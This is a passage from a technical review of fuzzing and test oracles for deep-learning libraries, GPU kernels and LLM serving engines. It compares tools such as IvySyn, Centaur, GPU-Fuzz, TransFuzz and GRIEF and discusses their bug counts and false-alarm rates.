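| Fuzzer | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| IvySyn | 71 | 23 |
| Atheris, with argument types supplied by IvySyn | 59 | 17 |
| Atheris, without them | 35 | 8 |

Supplying the types closed most of the gap, which suggests that knowing them mattered more than any other difference between the tools. IvySyn also took about 9 hours on TensorFlow against 85 for Atheris, partly because of the set-up. Each tool had up to 20 minutes per kernel. IvySyn stopped when it ran out of combinations, while Atheris used the full 20 minutes on every kernel it failed to crash, which adds up to 83 hours for 249 kernels.

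Fixed pools also miss some crashes. Over all the runs, Atheris found 12 crashes that IvySyn missed, eight of them with values that weren't in the pools. DocTer, an earlier tool that takes its rules from documentation, found 11 that IvySyn missed, partly because IvySyn fills each tensor with copies of a single number. Christou and colleagues chose their alterations after studying about 240 past TensorFlow CVEs as well as PyTorch bug reports, and they acknowledge that this may favour bugs in those two frameworks.

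*Your Fix Is My Exploit* (2025) presents a later fuzzer and reports 37 bugs, 22 of which were already present in the versions IvySyn had tested. IvySyn fuzzed only about half of the two frameworks' kernels and may never have run the faulty ones, so these 22 bugs don't necessarily show a weakness in its pools.

### Learning an operator's rules

Knowing the types isn't enough for `bmm`, because its rules relate one tensor to the other. Another approach is to write the rules down and give them to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of equations and inequalities. If the tensors have shapes $(a_1, a_2, a_3)$ and $(b_1, b_2, b_3)$, the remaining rules are

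$$a_1 = b_1, \qquad a_3 = b_2.$$

The solver might return the shapes (10, 3, 4) and (10, 4, 5), which `bmm` accepts. Most of the work is in finding the rules, and researchers have tried to get them from documentation, source code and trial runs.

DocTer extracts constraints on each parameter from its description in the documentation. This takes little effort, but Naziri and colleagues show that DocTer's five constraints for PyTorch's `add` leave out the rule for adding tensors of different shapes. PyTorch compares the tensors' lengths from the last dimension backwards, and each pair must be equal, or contain a 1, or have one length missing. Shapes (5, 3, 4, 1) and (3, 1, 1) can therefore be added. The rule is on a separate page of the documentation and involves both tensors, while DocTer handles one parameter at a time.

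Another tool, ACETest, starts from the places in the source code where a function reports an error and traces backwards to the conditions that lead there. In principle this gives the exact checks, but a check may sit behind so many function calls and loops that there are too many possible paths to follow.

For each of 183 functions, Molina and colleagues tried 10,000 inputs, recorded which ones the function accepted, and trained a small classifier to predict acceptance, mainly from the tensors' shapes. Adding the classifiers to ACETest as a filter raised the average share of valid inputs from about 29% to 61%.

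The filter also rejects some valid inputs. For one TensorFlow function, ACETest alone got 235 valid inputs out of 5,000. With the filter, it ran only 332 of the 5,000, and 143 of those were valid. The filter raised the rate from 7.3 to 14.3 valid inputs a second, but it lost about four in ten of the valid inputs, any of which might have revealed a bug.

Centaur, a tool Naziri and colleagues built, uses a language model to propose rules in a formal notation from a function's documentation and error messages, about 93 per function. It tests each rule on an average of 117 valid inputs and keeps only those that hold for all of them. It then leaves out one rule at a time and drops that rule for good if the validity ratio doesn't fall. This removes duplicates, which would narrow the search for no benefit.

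By default, the solver returns the same solution every time, so Centaur varies the inputs by forbidding some of the values it has already used and requiring new ones to come from randomly chosen ranges. Each solution fixes the shapes, types and range of values. Centaur then fills in the numbers at random, so it can make many inputs from one solution without running the solver again.

Centaur's validity ratio was 98.2% for PyTorch and 99.24% for TensorFlow. The paper's count of 26 bugs found is the number of reports submitted, of which developers confirmed 18 and rejected four. Only seven of the 26 were crashes, and in 15 the CPU and GPU gave different answers.

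### Bugs just outside the checks

A high validity ratio by itself is weak evidence that a generator will find bugs. A generator that always produced the same small tensor could score 100% on many functions and would find almost nothing. Centaur's inputs were valid far more often than those of ACETest or TitanFuzz, which uses a language model to write test programs, but the differences in code coverage were not statistically significant.

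Qin and colleagues gave their language model ready-made code for building tensors to use in its harnesses. When they removed this code, the validity ratio for PyTorch rose from 65% to 77%, but the harnesses reached 1,140 branches instead of 2,501 and found no crashes instead of two. The difference in crashes is small, but the drop in coverage is large. The simpler harnesses probably produced safer, more uniform inputs.

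A more basic reason not to aim for 100% is that many crashes happen because developers forgot a check. An input reveals a missing check by breaking a sensible rule that the function doesn't enforce. According to *Your Fix Is My Exploit*, missing checks caused most of the bugs it reports.

Centaur found a crash in a PyTorch function that splits an image's channels into groups and shuffles them. The function crashed when the caller asked for more groups than there were channels, which the documentation didn't forbid. A generator that had learned the sensible rule that groups can't outnumber channels would never have produced that input.

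A solver makes it easy to search for missing checks. The tester reverses one of a function's rules and keeps the rest. For `bmm`, this could mean keeping $a_1 = b_1$ and requiring $a_3 \neq b_2$. If the function returns a clear error, the check works. If it crashes or returns an answer, the check is missing or the rule was wrong. The tester repeats this for each rule. Because each input breaks only one rule, an earlier check is less likely to reject it for another reason. IvySyn does something similar but cruder when it combines a developer's original arguments with one extreme value.

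### Why GPU memory errors pass unnoticed

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once and starts them in blocks of fixed size. To process 1,000 numbers with blocks of 256 threads, a program needs four blocks, or 1,024 threads. The last 24 threads have no number to process, so every thread has to check its own index before it writes. Indices start at 0, so the correct condition is "less than 1,000". If the programmer writes "at most 1,000", one thread writes a number just past the end of the buffer.

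*Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, 2026) uses a mistake like this to explain why such errors go unnoticed. The overflow is too small to cause a fault on the GPU, and AddressSanitizer checks only the CPU's memory accesses. The memcheck tool in NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer checks every GPU access against the exact bounds of the buffer. The suite's racecheck tool looks for threads that interfere with each other's data, and its initcheck tool looks for reads of uninitialized memory.

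The fuzzer cuFuzz found 43 bugs in 14 programs, some of which call NVIDIA's closed-source libraries. Thirty of the bugs were in GPU code. Without the GPU sanitizers, cuFuzz found only 9 or 11 of the 43, depending on the set-up, all on the CPU side. This is strong evidence that an ordinary crash check is nearly useless for detecting GPU memory errors.

The sanitizers are slow, however. For inputs that reached the GPU, memcheck cut the number of runs per second by 39% and racecheck by 66%. In 24-hour sessions, the fuzzer found 28 bugs when it ran the sanitizers on every input and 36 when it ran them only on inputs that took a new path through the code.

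Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis also tested the common shortcut of fuzzing GPU functions without the CPU code that calls them. On nine open-source programs, it found 6 of the 14 GPU bugs and raised 16 false alarms. Many such false alarms come from inputs that the CPU code would have rejected. The missed bugs can start in the CPU code. In one case, a program requested more GPU memory than was available, ignored the error, and started the GPU function anyway. Reproducing each crash through the public interface, as IvySyn does, would remove many of the false alarms but wouldn't find the missed bugs.

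*CuFuzz* (2026) describes an unrelated tool with almost the same name. It translates GPU programs to run on a CPU, where existing fuzzers and memory checks work. This approach should be better at finding bugs in the program's logic than bugs that depend on how a real GPU schedules its threads.

### GPU-Fuzz and extreme parameters

Li and colleagues' GPU-Fuzz tool looks for the same kind of error inside the frameworks, at extreme values of an operator's parameters. Two of the researchers spent about a month deriving 45 constraints for 13 kinds of operator from the documentation. A solver uses these constraints to generate values for parameters such as the padding or the stride (the distance the grid of weights moves at each step).

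Solvers tend to return values at the edge of the allowed range, such as 0 for "at least 0". Edge values are useful, but GPU-Fuzz needs many different ones. After each solution, it picks a parameter at random and forbids its current value. If the stride was 10, the next solution must have a different stride. The next step might forbid the current grid size as well. These restrictions accumulate, so the solver has to return combinations it hasn't tried. GPU-Fuzz then runs each combination under Compute Sanitizer.

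Extreme combinations of inputs can overflow the sizes GPU code relies on. In one PyTorch bug, the CPU code counted elements in 64 bits and then converted the count to 32 bits, so a very large count wrapped around. PyTorch used the wrong count to decide how many threads to start, and the GPU code wrote outside its buffer. The fix is to keep the count in 64 bits or reject it if it doesn't fit in 32.

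Other tools could not have found this bug if they capped tensor sizes. In Qin and colleagues' example harness, a tensor has at most three dimensions, each shorter than 16, and so at most 3,375 elements. Centaur also limits tensor size to avoid running out of memory. These limits are sensible for speed, but they prevent the tools from triggering most overflows in size calculations.

In the GPU-Fuzz paper's table, five of the 13 bugs are silent memory errors, or six counting a silent read that led to a later crash. The paper concludes that most of its bugs were silent memory errors, but that is true only among the seven that involved illegal memory access.

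The paper also compares GPU-Fuzz with NNSmith, a tool that generates whole networks to test the compilers that optimise them. In four-hour runs on PyTorch, GPU-Fuzz reported an average of 26 memory errors and NNSmith reported none. The 26 must include many repeats, since the whole project found only seven distinct memory bugs. The paper doesn't say whether NNSmith ran under Compute Sanitizer. If it didn't, NNSmith may have triggered silent errors that went undetected.

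### Choosing an approach

| What the tester wants to check | Approach to try | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of operators that already have tests | Typed pools of awkward values, started from those tests | Finds only what the pools contain |
| One operator with many branches for shapes and types | Coverage-guided fuzzing with a harness | Size limits in the harness |
| An operator whose arguments constrain each other | Rules and a solver, including inputs that break one rule | Wrong or missing rules |
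| GPU code | Extreme sizes under Compute Sanitizer | Slow |
| A trained model's numerical behaviour | Novelty of activations | Few memory errors |

Typed pools are a good place to start because they need no harnesses and finish quickly. A maintainer can also add a value to the pool each time someone reports a new bug.

It is less clear how much coverage guidance adds after that. Qin and colleagues found 42 new bugs with coverage-guided harnesses and beat three other tools, but they didn't compare their method with IvySyn or run it with the coverage feedback turned off. Speed may explain part of the result. On PyTorch, their harnesses produced 17 times as many inputs as ACETest in the same time. On TensorFlow, the two produced about the same number, and the difference in coverage was marginal after three minutes. The harnesses still found 21 crashes, while ACETest found three, probably because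 95% of the harnesses' inputs were valid, compared with 39% of ACETest's.

Writing rules by hand makes sense for a few operators with complicated size calculations, such as convolution and pooling. Writing them for hundreds of functions would take years at GPU-Fuzz's rate. Naziri and colleagues had a language model propose the rules instead, for about 30 cents per PyTorch function.

The time needed to review findings may matter more than any of this overhead. Qin and colleagues spent 10 to 30 minutes on each potential bug, so 100 findings would take about 17 to 50 hours. An approach with many false alarms can easily add more staff time than it saves in computing time.

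Testers who compare approaches should count distinct bugs that developers confirm, and use the validity ratio mainly for diagnosis. A ratio of 5% usually means the generator is missing a rule. If the ratio is 99% but coverage has stopped growing, the inputs are probably too similar, and the tester should widen the ranges or start breaking rules.

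## Recognising a wrong result when nothing crashes

A tester who generates good inputs still has to notice when the output is wrong. A crash is easy to notice, but a wrong number is harder to recognise because people usually run the program to find out the number. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018) describes this problem for training code, where no test oracle can verify the parameters a program has learned.

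In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classified 929 bugs from closed reports on five engines, including llama.cpp and vLLM. A few bugs had more than one symptom. The results give an idea of how much a crash-only oracle would miss.

| Symptom | All bugs | Bugs while running a model |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 65% | 55% |
| Unexpected output | 13% | 18% |
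| A feature fails | 11% | 14% |
| Abnormal speed or memory use | 6% | 8% |
| Hang | 4% | 5% |
| Silent error | 1% | 1% |

Over 35% of the bugs showed symptoms other than a crash. A time limit would catch the hangs, but not the rest. The true share of wrong outputs is probably higher, because someone has to notice a wrong output before reporting it. In eight of the 12 silent errors, the tool was converting a model to another format and produced an incorrect file that looked complete, with no warning.

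The engine generated wrong text in 102 cases, which Liu and colleagues sorted by symptom: garbled characters (37), meaningless text (20), answers that varied between set-ups even with randomness turned off (17), abnormal length (15) and repetition (13). A script can check for garbled characters or endless repetition without knowing the right answer, but a model can repeat itself even when the engine is working correctly. Inconsistent answers are better evidence of a software fault, and most of the oracles below check for some kind of inconsistency.

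### Why correct programs disagree

Two correct programs can give different results because floating-point numbers are rounded after each step. Near $10^8$, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so $10^8 + 1$ rounds back to $10^8$. This means that

$$(10^8 + 1) - 10^8 = 0, \qquad (10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1.$$

A CPU may add up a list from start to end, while a GPU splits it among threads and then combines their partial sums. The two can therefore give different sums even if neither has a bug.

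Testers allow for this with a tolerance. The usual rule accepts an output $o$ against a reference $r$ if

$$|o - r| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol} \times |r|.$$

For 32-bit numbers, PyTorch's default tolerances are 0.00001 absolute (atol) and 0.0000013 relative (rtol). If the reference is 100, the output may be off by up to 0.00014. The two sums above differ by 1, far more than the rule allows, so the tester would get a false alarm. A tolerance loose enough to prevent it would also accept 0 in place of 1 everywhere else.

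*Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) gives examples of both kinds of mistake. One test of vLLM's code for Mamba2, a language model design, set both parts of the tolerance to 0.5, so it would accept anything from 0 to 2 where the right answer was 1. The code had a wrong memory offset that corrupted some outputs, and the developers tightened the tolerance to between 0.005 and 0.01 when they fixed it. The loose tolerance may not have been the main problem, though, because the test also compared only a small part of the output, and when Shi replayed the fault, the old tolerance caught it in 75 of 80 runs.

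Tolerances that are too tight waste developers' time. PyTorch's default tolerances flagged 24% of correct runs of Liger-Kernel, a library of GPU code for language models. The reference was often less accurate than Liger-Kernel. In one case Liger-Kernel returned 0.00146484, and a 64-bit calculation gave 0.00146491. The 16-bit PyTorch reference gave 0.0018158, about 24% too high, so the test would have reported a bug in Liger-Kernel when the error was in the reference.

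Shi also planted 53 faults in Liger and tried 400 ways of setting the tolerances. With at most 1% false alarms on each group of inputs, the best setting caught 31 faults. Allowing up to 10% false alarms raised this to 42. Every setting that caught 50 faults also flagged at least 12% of correct runs on the main inputs and at least 35% on a harder set.

A tester can reduce the problem by calculating the reference result in 64 bits and setting the tolerance on the same kinds of input the fuzzer will produce. One Liger function needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs but 0.125 on awkward ones. Shi's tool uses the inputs and the places where the program rounds to calculate a separate limit for each output number. It found 50 of the 53 faults with no false alarms. However, someone has to describe the rounding steps for each function, and the check typically took 83 times as long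 as the function itself.

### Comparing two implementations

The simplest differential test runs the same function on a CPU and a GPU, but its results still need interpretation. Naziri and colleagues reported two outputs that differed by about 1.07 billion, and the developers rejected the report because the devices used different numerical libraries. If both outputs were near $10^{16}$, the gap would be about one part in 10 million. Ordinary rounding could explain that, because neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are equally far apart. The gap would be hard to defend if the correct answer were near 1.

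The CPU and GPU versions of a function can also share a mistake, because the same team may have written both from the same wrong formula. Comparing different frameworks helps catch these mistakes. In *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing*, Duan, Dong and colleagues (2026) matched 2,563 functions from seven libraries into 676 groups that should do the same thing. They first ran each group on an ordinary input and dropped any group whose functions gave different results, since functions with similar names can have different defaults. They then fuzzed each remaining group for 60 seconds.

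Their fuzzer, XAMT, steers towards inputs that increase the disagreement, which it measures as the variance of the outputs divided by the square of their mean. Outputs of 2.0 and 2.2 score about 0.002, while 2.0 and 2.6 score about 0.017. This score gives the fuzzer the gradual feedback that an ordinary steered check lacks. Random alteration reached 47 of the 72 final cases in the same time, though the comparison somewhat favours XAMT because the 72 were the cases it had found.

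XAMT produced 109 candidates, and the researchers kept 72 after reproducing and examining them. Some of the 37 they discarded (34%) may have been repeats. Only four of the 72 were crashes. Developers have confirmed 25 of the 72 and fixed 23 of those, while 41 reports are still pending. One of the fixed bugs made TensorFlow's inverse error function return infinity for the largest 32-bit number below 1, when the answer should be about 3.83.

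The researchers also replayed 50 of the cases on both a CPU and a GPU, and none showed a difference. This is good evidence that comparing CPU and GPU results misses a whole class of bugs, although other inputs might have exposed some of them.

A disagreement between libraries isn't enough to determine which one is wrong. A majority vote among several libraries is unreliable if they share code. In this experiment, for instance, Keras ran on top of TensorFlow. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that finding the source of a mismatch requires further diagnosis.

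### Compiled and uncompiled models

PyTorch can run a model line by line or first compile it into faster code. Both versions should produce the same output, so the uncompiled version's output can serve as the reference. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) uses this comparison and treats a model that crashes in both versions as an invalid test.

Compilers can easily go wrong when two names refer to the same memory. Suppose `x` holds the numbers 1 and 2, and `y` is a view of the first one. If the program adds 10 to both numbers in `x`, `y` should become 11. A compiler that treats `y` as a separate copy may return 1 instead.

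*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 confirmed bugs in which compiled models gave wrong outputs. Errors in handling in-place changes were the most common type, at 21.6%. Five existing testing tools together detected only 33.8% of the bugs in the paper's benchmark, partly because many bugs depend on ordinary Python operations around the arithmetic, which those tools don't generate.

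The researchers then built AlignGuard, which uses a language model to rewrite existing tests to include the patterns behind past bugs. It found 23 new bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority. This is a stronger result than a larger number of unconfirmed reports, but the false-alarm rate can't be calculated from it because the 23 don't include disagreements that turned out to be harmless.

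Some compiler bugs can be detected without a numerical tolerance. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiled program that ignored a user's definition of equality and so gave the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. Of the study's 123 bugs in the part of the compiler that reads Python code, 28 were inconsistencies like this and 88 were crashes.

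### Relations that must hold

When there is no second implementation to compare against, a tester can use metamorphic testing, which checks whether results from the same program relate to each other as they should. For example, multiplying $a$ by $b$ should give the same result as multiplying $b$ by $a$, and a model should give the same answers after someone saves and reloads it. The multiplication results can be compared exactly because swapping two factors doesn't change the rounding, but a test that regroups a sum needs a tolerance because regrouping can change the rounding.

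A relation can also hold when answers are wrong. A multiplication function that always returned 0 would pass the swapping test. The relation also has to be true of the function under test. The swapping test would report a bug in a correct `fmod`, which returns the remainder of a division, because dividing 7 by 3 leaves 1 and dividing 3 by 7 leaves 3.

In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) take their relations and other checks from old bug reports. Their tool, TransFuzz, went through 7,466 past PyTorch issues. From each suitable report, a language model extracts the faulty function, the conditions that trigger the bug and a check that detects it. TransFuzz then looks for functions that do a similar job and has the model adapt the conditions and the check to each one.

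An old bug report described a function that checks whether an NVIDIA GPU supports a number format. On a machine without an NVIDIA GPU, the function raised an error when it should have returned false. TransFuzz applied the same check to the matching function for Intel GPUs and found a bug there too.

A transferred check can easily be wrong, so the tool reviews each finding in three ways. It compares the new symptom with the old one, determines whether a correct function could fail the check, and tests whether the developers' reason for calling the original behaviour a bug also applies to the new case. The second review rejected an attempt to transfer the swapping test from multiplication to `fmod`.

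TransFuzz found 79 bugs, of which 31 were silent bugs in PyTorch and the rest were crashes in three libraries. The false-alarm rate for silent bugs was 28.58%, or about two false alarms for every five real bugs. Twenty-three of the 31 silent bugs had been in PyTorch for more than three years, and comparing CPU and GPU results could not detect 30 of the 31. The PyTorch run cost about $89 in language model fees.

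The 31 bugs counted as "silent" include much more than wrong numbers. Seven were misleading messages and one was a slowdown. Only four were classed as "wrong outputs", and two of those were in functions that report whether a feature is available.

Even developers can struggle to tell whether a finding is a bug. In one case, compiled and uncompiled code gave different gradients for an attention function. The report passed all of TransFuzz's reviews, and PyTorch's developers first marked it high priority. After several rounds of discussion, they decided the difference was acceptable rounding error.

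### Checking gradients numerically

A gradient describes how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust a model, so a wrong one can spoil the model without any error message. Libraries calculate gradients with rules from calculus, and a tester can check them by moving the input a small distance $\epsilon$ each way:

$$f'(x) \approx \frac{f(x+\epsilon) - f(x-\epsilon)}{2\epsilon}.$$

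For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$ with $\epsilon = 0.001$, the central-difference estimate of the derivative is $(9.006001 - 8.994001)/0.002 = 6$. If the library returns 3, it has probably lost the factor of 2 in the derivative $2x$.

*Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) compared this estimate with the gradients from the two methods that libraries use. Reverse mode works from the output back to the inputs, and forward mode works from the inputs to the output. Comparing them helps catch errors like one in PyTorch's function for adding up the diagonal of a matrix. For a matrix with four rows and two columns, only the two entries on the diagonal should have a gradient of 1, but reverse mode gave three entries that gradient.

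The numerical estimate catches mistakes that both modes share. PyTorch's `hardshrink` function sets inputs within a chosen threshold of 0 to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. With a threshold of 0, it changes nothing, so its gradient is 1 everywhere. At an input of 0, both modes returned a gradient of 0, while the numerical estimate correctly gave 1.

The estimate also causes false alarms. For example, the absolute value function has a slope of −1 to the left of 0 and 1 to the right, so it has no single correct gradient at 0. Yang and colleagues therefore tested five random points nearby and ignored the disagreement if the output or slope differed there. They also excluded functions that change the precision of their input, because rounding can make the estimated gradient 0. Near 16, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.01 apart, so moving the input by 0.0001 doesn't change the output.

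These two filters cut the false-alarm rate of the gradient check from 66.7% to 22.4%. The rate for the whole tool, which also compared outputs, was 19.3%. The tool found 173 bugs in four libraries. Developers confirmed 144, including 107 in the gradient code, and rejected six. A wider search around each point would have removed more false alarms, but at ten times the distance the filter also removed two real PyTorch bugs.

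### Watching for not-a-number values

Checking for NaN takes little compute and needs no reference result to compare against. The check is most useful when every input is an ordinary number for which the function should have an answer. *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (2026) lists a PyTorch report of NaN gradients from `torch.norm`, which calculates the length of a vector, on small 16-bit inputs. Underflow could explain a case like this. Squaring 0.0001 gives $10^{-8}$, which a 16-bit number rounds to 0. The calculated length is then 0, and dividing a zero entry by it gives NaN.

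NaN also breaks carelessly written comparisons. Any greater-than comparison with a NaN is false, so the line `if abs(a - b) > tolerance: report` never reports a NaN. Duan and colleagues avoid this by comparing the positions of NaNs and infinities before they compare the remaining numbers.

Comparing the positions of NaNs also catches NaNs that spread too far. In one case, an input containing NaN should have produced three NaNs in a table of nine entries, but JAX returned nine. A check for the presence of any NaN would have flagged the correct result too.

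### What each check adds to a steered check

A steered check starts from the final answer, such as "no face", whereas most of the checks above start from a number inside the program.

| Check | What a failure establishes | What it leaves open or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steered check | The final answer changed | Whether the software, the damaged input or the model is to blame |
| Two implementations | They differ by more than the tolerance | Which one is wrong, and any mistake they share |
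| Relation that must hold | The program broke the rule, if the rule applies | Wrong results that obey the rule |
| Gradient check | The gradient doesn't match the function as written | Whether the function itself is right |
| NaN check | The program produced an undefined result | Wrong results that are ordinary numbers |

A tester can run several of these checks on the same input. *Large Language Models are Edge-Case Fuzzers* (2023), for example, combined crash, CPU–GPU and gradient checks.

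A tester can also build a differential test into a steered check. The earlier example did this with a second decoder, and a second version of the model does the same for prediction code:

```
a = model_under_test(picture)
b = reference_model(picture)
if top_label(a) != top_label(b) and largest_gap(a, b) > tolerance:
    crash
```

Both versions receive the same picture and use the same weights, so neither a damaged picture nor an ordinary mistake by the model can explain the disagreement. The tolerance removes borderline cases where rounding alone changes the label.

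### When a wrong number matters for security

A wrong number is a security problem if an outsider can cause it and it changes an outcome that someone relies on. Most of the bugs in this section have not met both conditions.

The size of an error is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose a malware scanner blocks every file that scores at least 0.5. An error that lowers a score from 0.98 to 0.91 is large but changes nothing, while an error that lowers it from 0.5002 to 0.4998 lets the file through, even though it is within Duan and colleagues' tolerance of 0.001. Legitimate rounding could also cause such a small change, and an attacker who can produce files this close to the limit has little need for a bug. A convincing example of an exploitable bug is a file that correct software scores well above 0.5 and the faulty software scores below it.

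As with tensor shapes, someone who supplies a model file usually has far more control over such numbers than someone who uploads a photograph. Gradient bugs mostly affect training, so an attacker would usually need some control over the training data or code. These bugs can still do damage without an attacker. Li, Li and colleagues describe a compiler bug that stopped the language model OLMo from training properly.

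TransFuzz's findings received 12 CVEs, 11 for crashes and one for a silent bug. The latter, CVE-2025-2149, concerns a component that PyTorch saved and reloaded incorrectly. It isn't obvious how an outsider would exploit this, since a model's owner normally saves it. A CVE for a wrong result is therefore weak evidence of a practical attack unless the report explains who can trigger the error and which decision it changes.

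## Fuzzing servers that run language models for many users

Most fuzzers give a program one input at a time. A server that runs a language model for many users can handle each request correctly in isolation but fail when certain requests overlap. An ordinary customer can then attack it by sending valid requests. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced GRIEF, a fuzzer that looks for such failures. They ran it on vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source inference engines. GRIEF, like steered fuzzing, comes from the University of Maryland.

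### What requests share

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each one the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory. Reading them once for several requests is much faster than reading them separately for each, so the engine processes requests from different users together in a batch. Requests join the batch when they arrive and leave when they finish, so which requests run together depends on timing.

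For every token, the model also computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, which it needs again when later tokens refer back to that token. The engine stores them in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. It divides this cache into blocks, assigns blocks to each request and reclaims them when the request ends. If a block has room for 16 tokens, a request of 20 tokens gets two blocks and leaves 12 places unused in the second. Those places may still hold numbers from the previous user's request, which is harmless as long as the engine ignores them.

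Many requests start with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions. With prefix sharing, the engine computes the keys and values for that text once and lets later requests use the same blocks. In llm-d's *KVCache Wins You Can See*, sending a model the same prompt of about 10,000 tokens a second time cut the wait for the first token of the answer from 4.3 seconds to 0.6. But sharing requires the engine to track which requests are using each block. If it finds a block for one request but doesn't immediately mark it as taken, another request can claim and overwrite the block. Finding and marking the block in a single step prevents this.

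The engine must also track adapters, the small files of extra weights that customise a model. According to SGLang's *LoRA Serving*, one batch can contain requests for up to eight different adapters by default. An adapter can change the keys and values, so the engine must not reuse a block computed with one adapter for a request that uses another.

### Timed traces as inputs

GRIEF's input is a trace, a list of things that clients do and when they do them. A very small one might look like this:

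| Time | Event | Request | Prompt family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Send | 1 | A |
| 5 ms | Send | 2 | B |
| 40 ms | Cancel | 1 | |
| 60 ms | Send | 3 | A |

Requests 1 and 3 belong to the same prompt family, so they contain the same text, and GRIEF can compare the answers to it under different conditions. GRIEF writes each prompt with a beginning that other families can share and an ending specific to its family, which lets it control how much of the cache two requests should have in common.

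The fuzzer alters traces in three ways. It can change the timing, for example by moving request 3 to 39 ms, just before the cancellation. It can add, remove or change events, including cancellations, disconnections and pauses, to test how the engine cleans up after a request. It can splice parts of several traces together. After splicing, GRIEF shifts the times, renumbers the requests and deletes any cancellation whose request is no longer in the trace, so that the new trace still makes sense.

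GRIEF uses response times, the outcome of each request, resource use and cache events to decide which traces to keep and alter further. It keeps traces that produce anomalies or put the server under heavy load. It also uses this feedback to splice traces, for instance by lining up a part of one trace that fills the cache with a busy period from another. Code coverage would be much less useful here, because two traces can run the same code in a different order and only one may fail. However, Zhao and colleagues don't compare GRIEF with random traces, so it is unclear how much the feedback helps.

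After each trace, GRIEF checks for crashes, timeouts, stalls, a much longer wait for the first token, corrupted answers, and cache memory that the engine never reclaimed. It also checks whether the server's behaviour matches the events in the trace, so an answer that keeps arriving after a cancellation would presumably count as suspicious. Checking for more than crashes matters because, as Liu and colleagues found, more than a third of inference-engine bugs don't show up as crashes.

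### Telling a fault from rounding

Even without a bug, rounding can change answers and response times can vary. GRIEF therefore replays suspicious traces under controlled conditions, with the engine always choosing the most likely token. If the replay gives the same answer as the original run, GRIEF dismisses the case. Otherwise it looks at the first token that differs, since later tokens follow different text and aren't useful for the comparison.

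The comparison uses log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token. Let $L$ be the log-probability on replay. The gap is

$$\Delta = L(\text{replayed token}) - L(\text{original token}).$$

GRIEF treats the difference as harmless if the original token is still among the $N$ most likely tokens and $\Delta$ is below a tolerance. Zhao and colleagues don't give values for either setting. With a tolerance of 0.5, two invented cases would come out as follows:

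| Original token | Replayed token | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.70 (49.7%) | −0.69 (50.2%) | 0.01 | Harmless near tie |
| −9.2 (0.01%) | −0.02 (98%) | 9.18 | Probable fault |

In the first case, a tiny rounding difference can swap the two tokens. In the second, the replayed token is almost 10,000 times as likely as the original, so the server probably did something different in the original run, such as reading the wrong cache block. Whether a case in between counts as a fault depends on the tolerance. An original token at −1.6 (20%) and a replayed one at −0.4 (67%) are 1.2 apart, which counts as a fault with a tolerance of 0.5 but as harmless with a tolerance of 2.

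The replay has to leave out whatever caused the interference. If the replay reproduced the fault exactly, the two answers would match and the rule would filter out a real bug.

GRIEF can also read a stream of cache events from the engine, which sometimes reveals a fault before any answer changes. For example, it looks for a cache block used by two requests with different adapters, or for two different pieces of text stored under the same fingerprint. It reports such an anomaly only if the anomaly recurs in at least two thirds of the replays, such as two of three or four of five.

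If random noise produces the anomaly in 30% of replays, it would pass the test 22% of the time with three replays, but only 3% of the time with five. A real timing bug that appears in 30% of replays has the same odds, so GRIEF would usually dismiss it. This follows from their confirmation method, which Zhao and colleagues call deliberately conservative.

### How many bugs GRIEF found

The main campaigns ran for eight hours on each engine, using Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with only half a billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues sort the findings by effect:

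| Effect | Found | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or broken isolation | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10 |

The paper reports 15 bugs and two CVEs in its text, but its table lists 13 bugs. Both list 10 bugs as confirmed, which is the better number to use. By July, a university article, *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026), reported 16 bugs and four CVEs, still with 10 confirmed.

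Neither account gives the number of suspicious traces that GRIEF dismissed or the number of reports that developers rejected, so readers cannot calculate a false-alarm rate.

### Fluent wrong answers and a disputed CVE

The most worrying case is CVE-2026-7141, in which vLLM gave users fluent but wrong answers. To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues switched to an eight-billion-parameter model and gave it school maths problems with known answers. They ran each problem alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that triggered the fault, with ten trials of each. The answers changed only when the problem ran alongside the request that triggered the fault.

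One problem asks how many baby outfits a woman has after receiving 24, then twice as many again, then 15 more. The model normally answered 87, but when it ran alongside the triggering request, it left out the first 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials. In another problem, it gave a wrong answer, 3,200, before working out the correct one, 1,240. In a third, it reached the correct answer, 20, but kept rechecking until it reached its length limit. The marking script took the last number in the output, 40, so the script is partly responsible for that error. These examples show that the effect exists, but Zhao and colleagues don't report what share of the problems went wrong.

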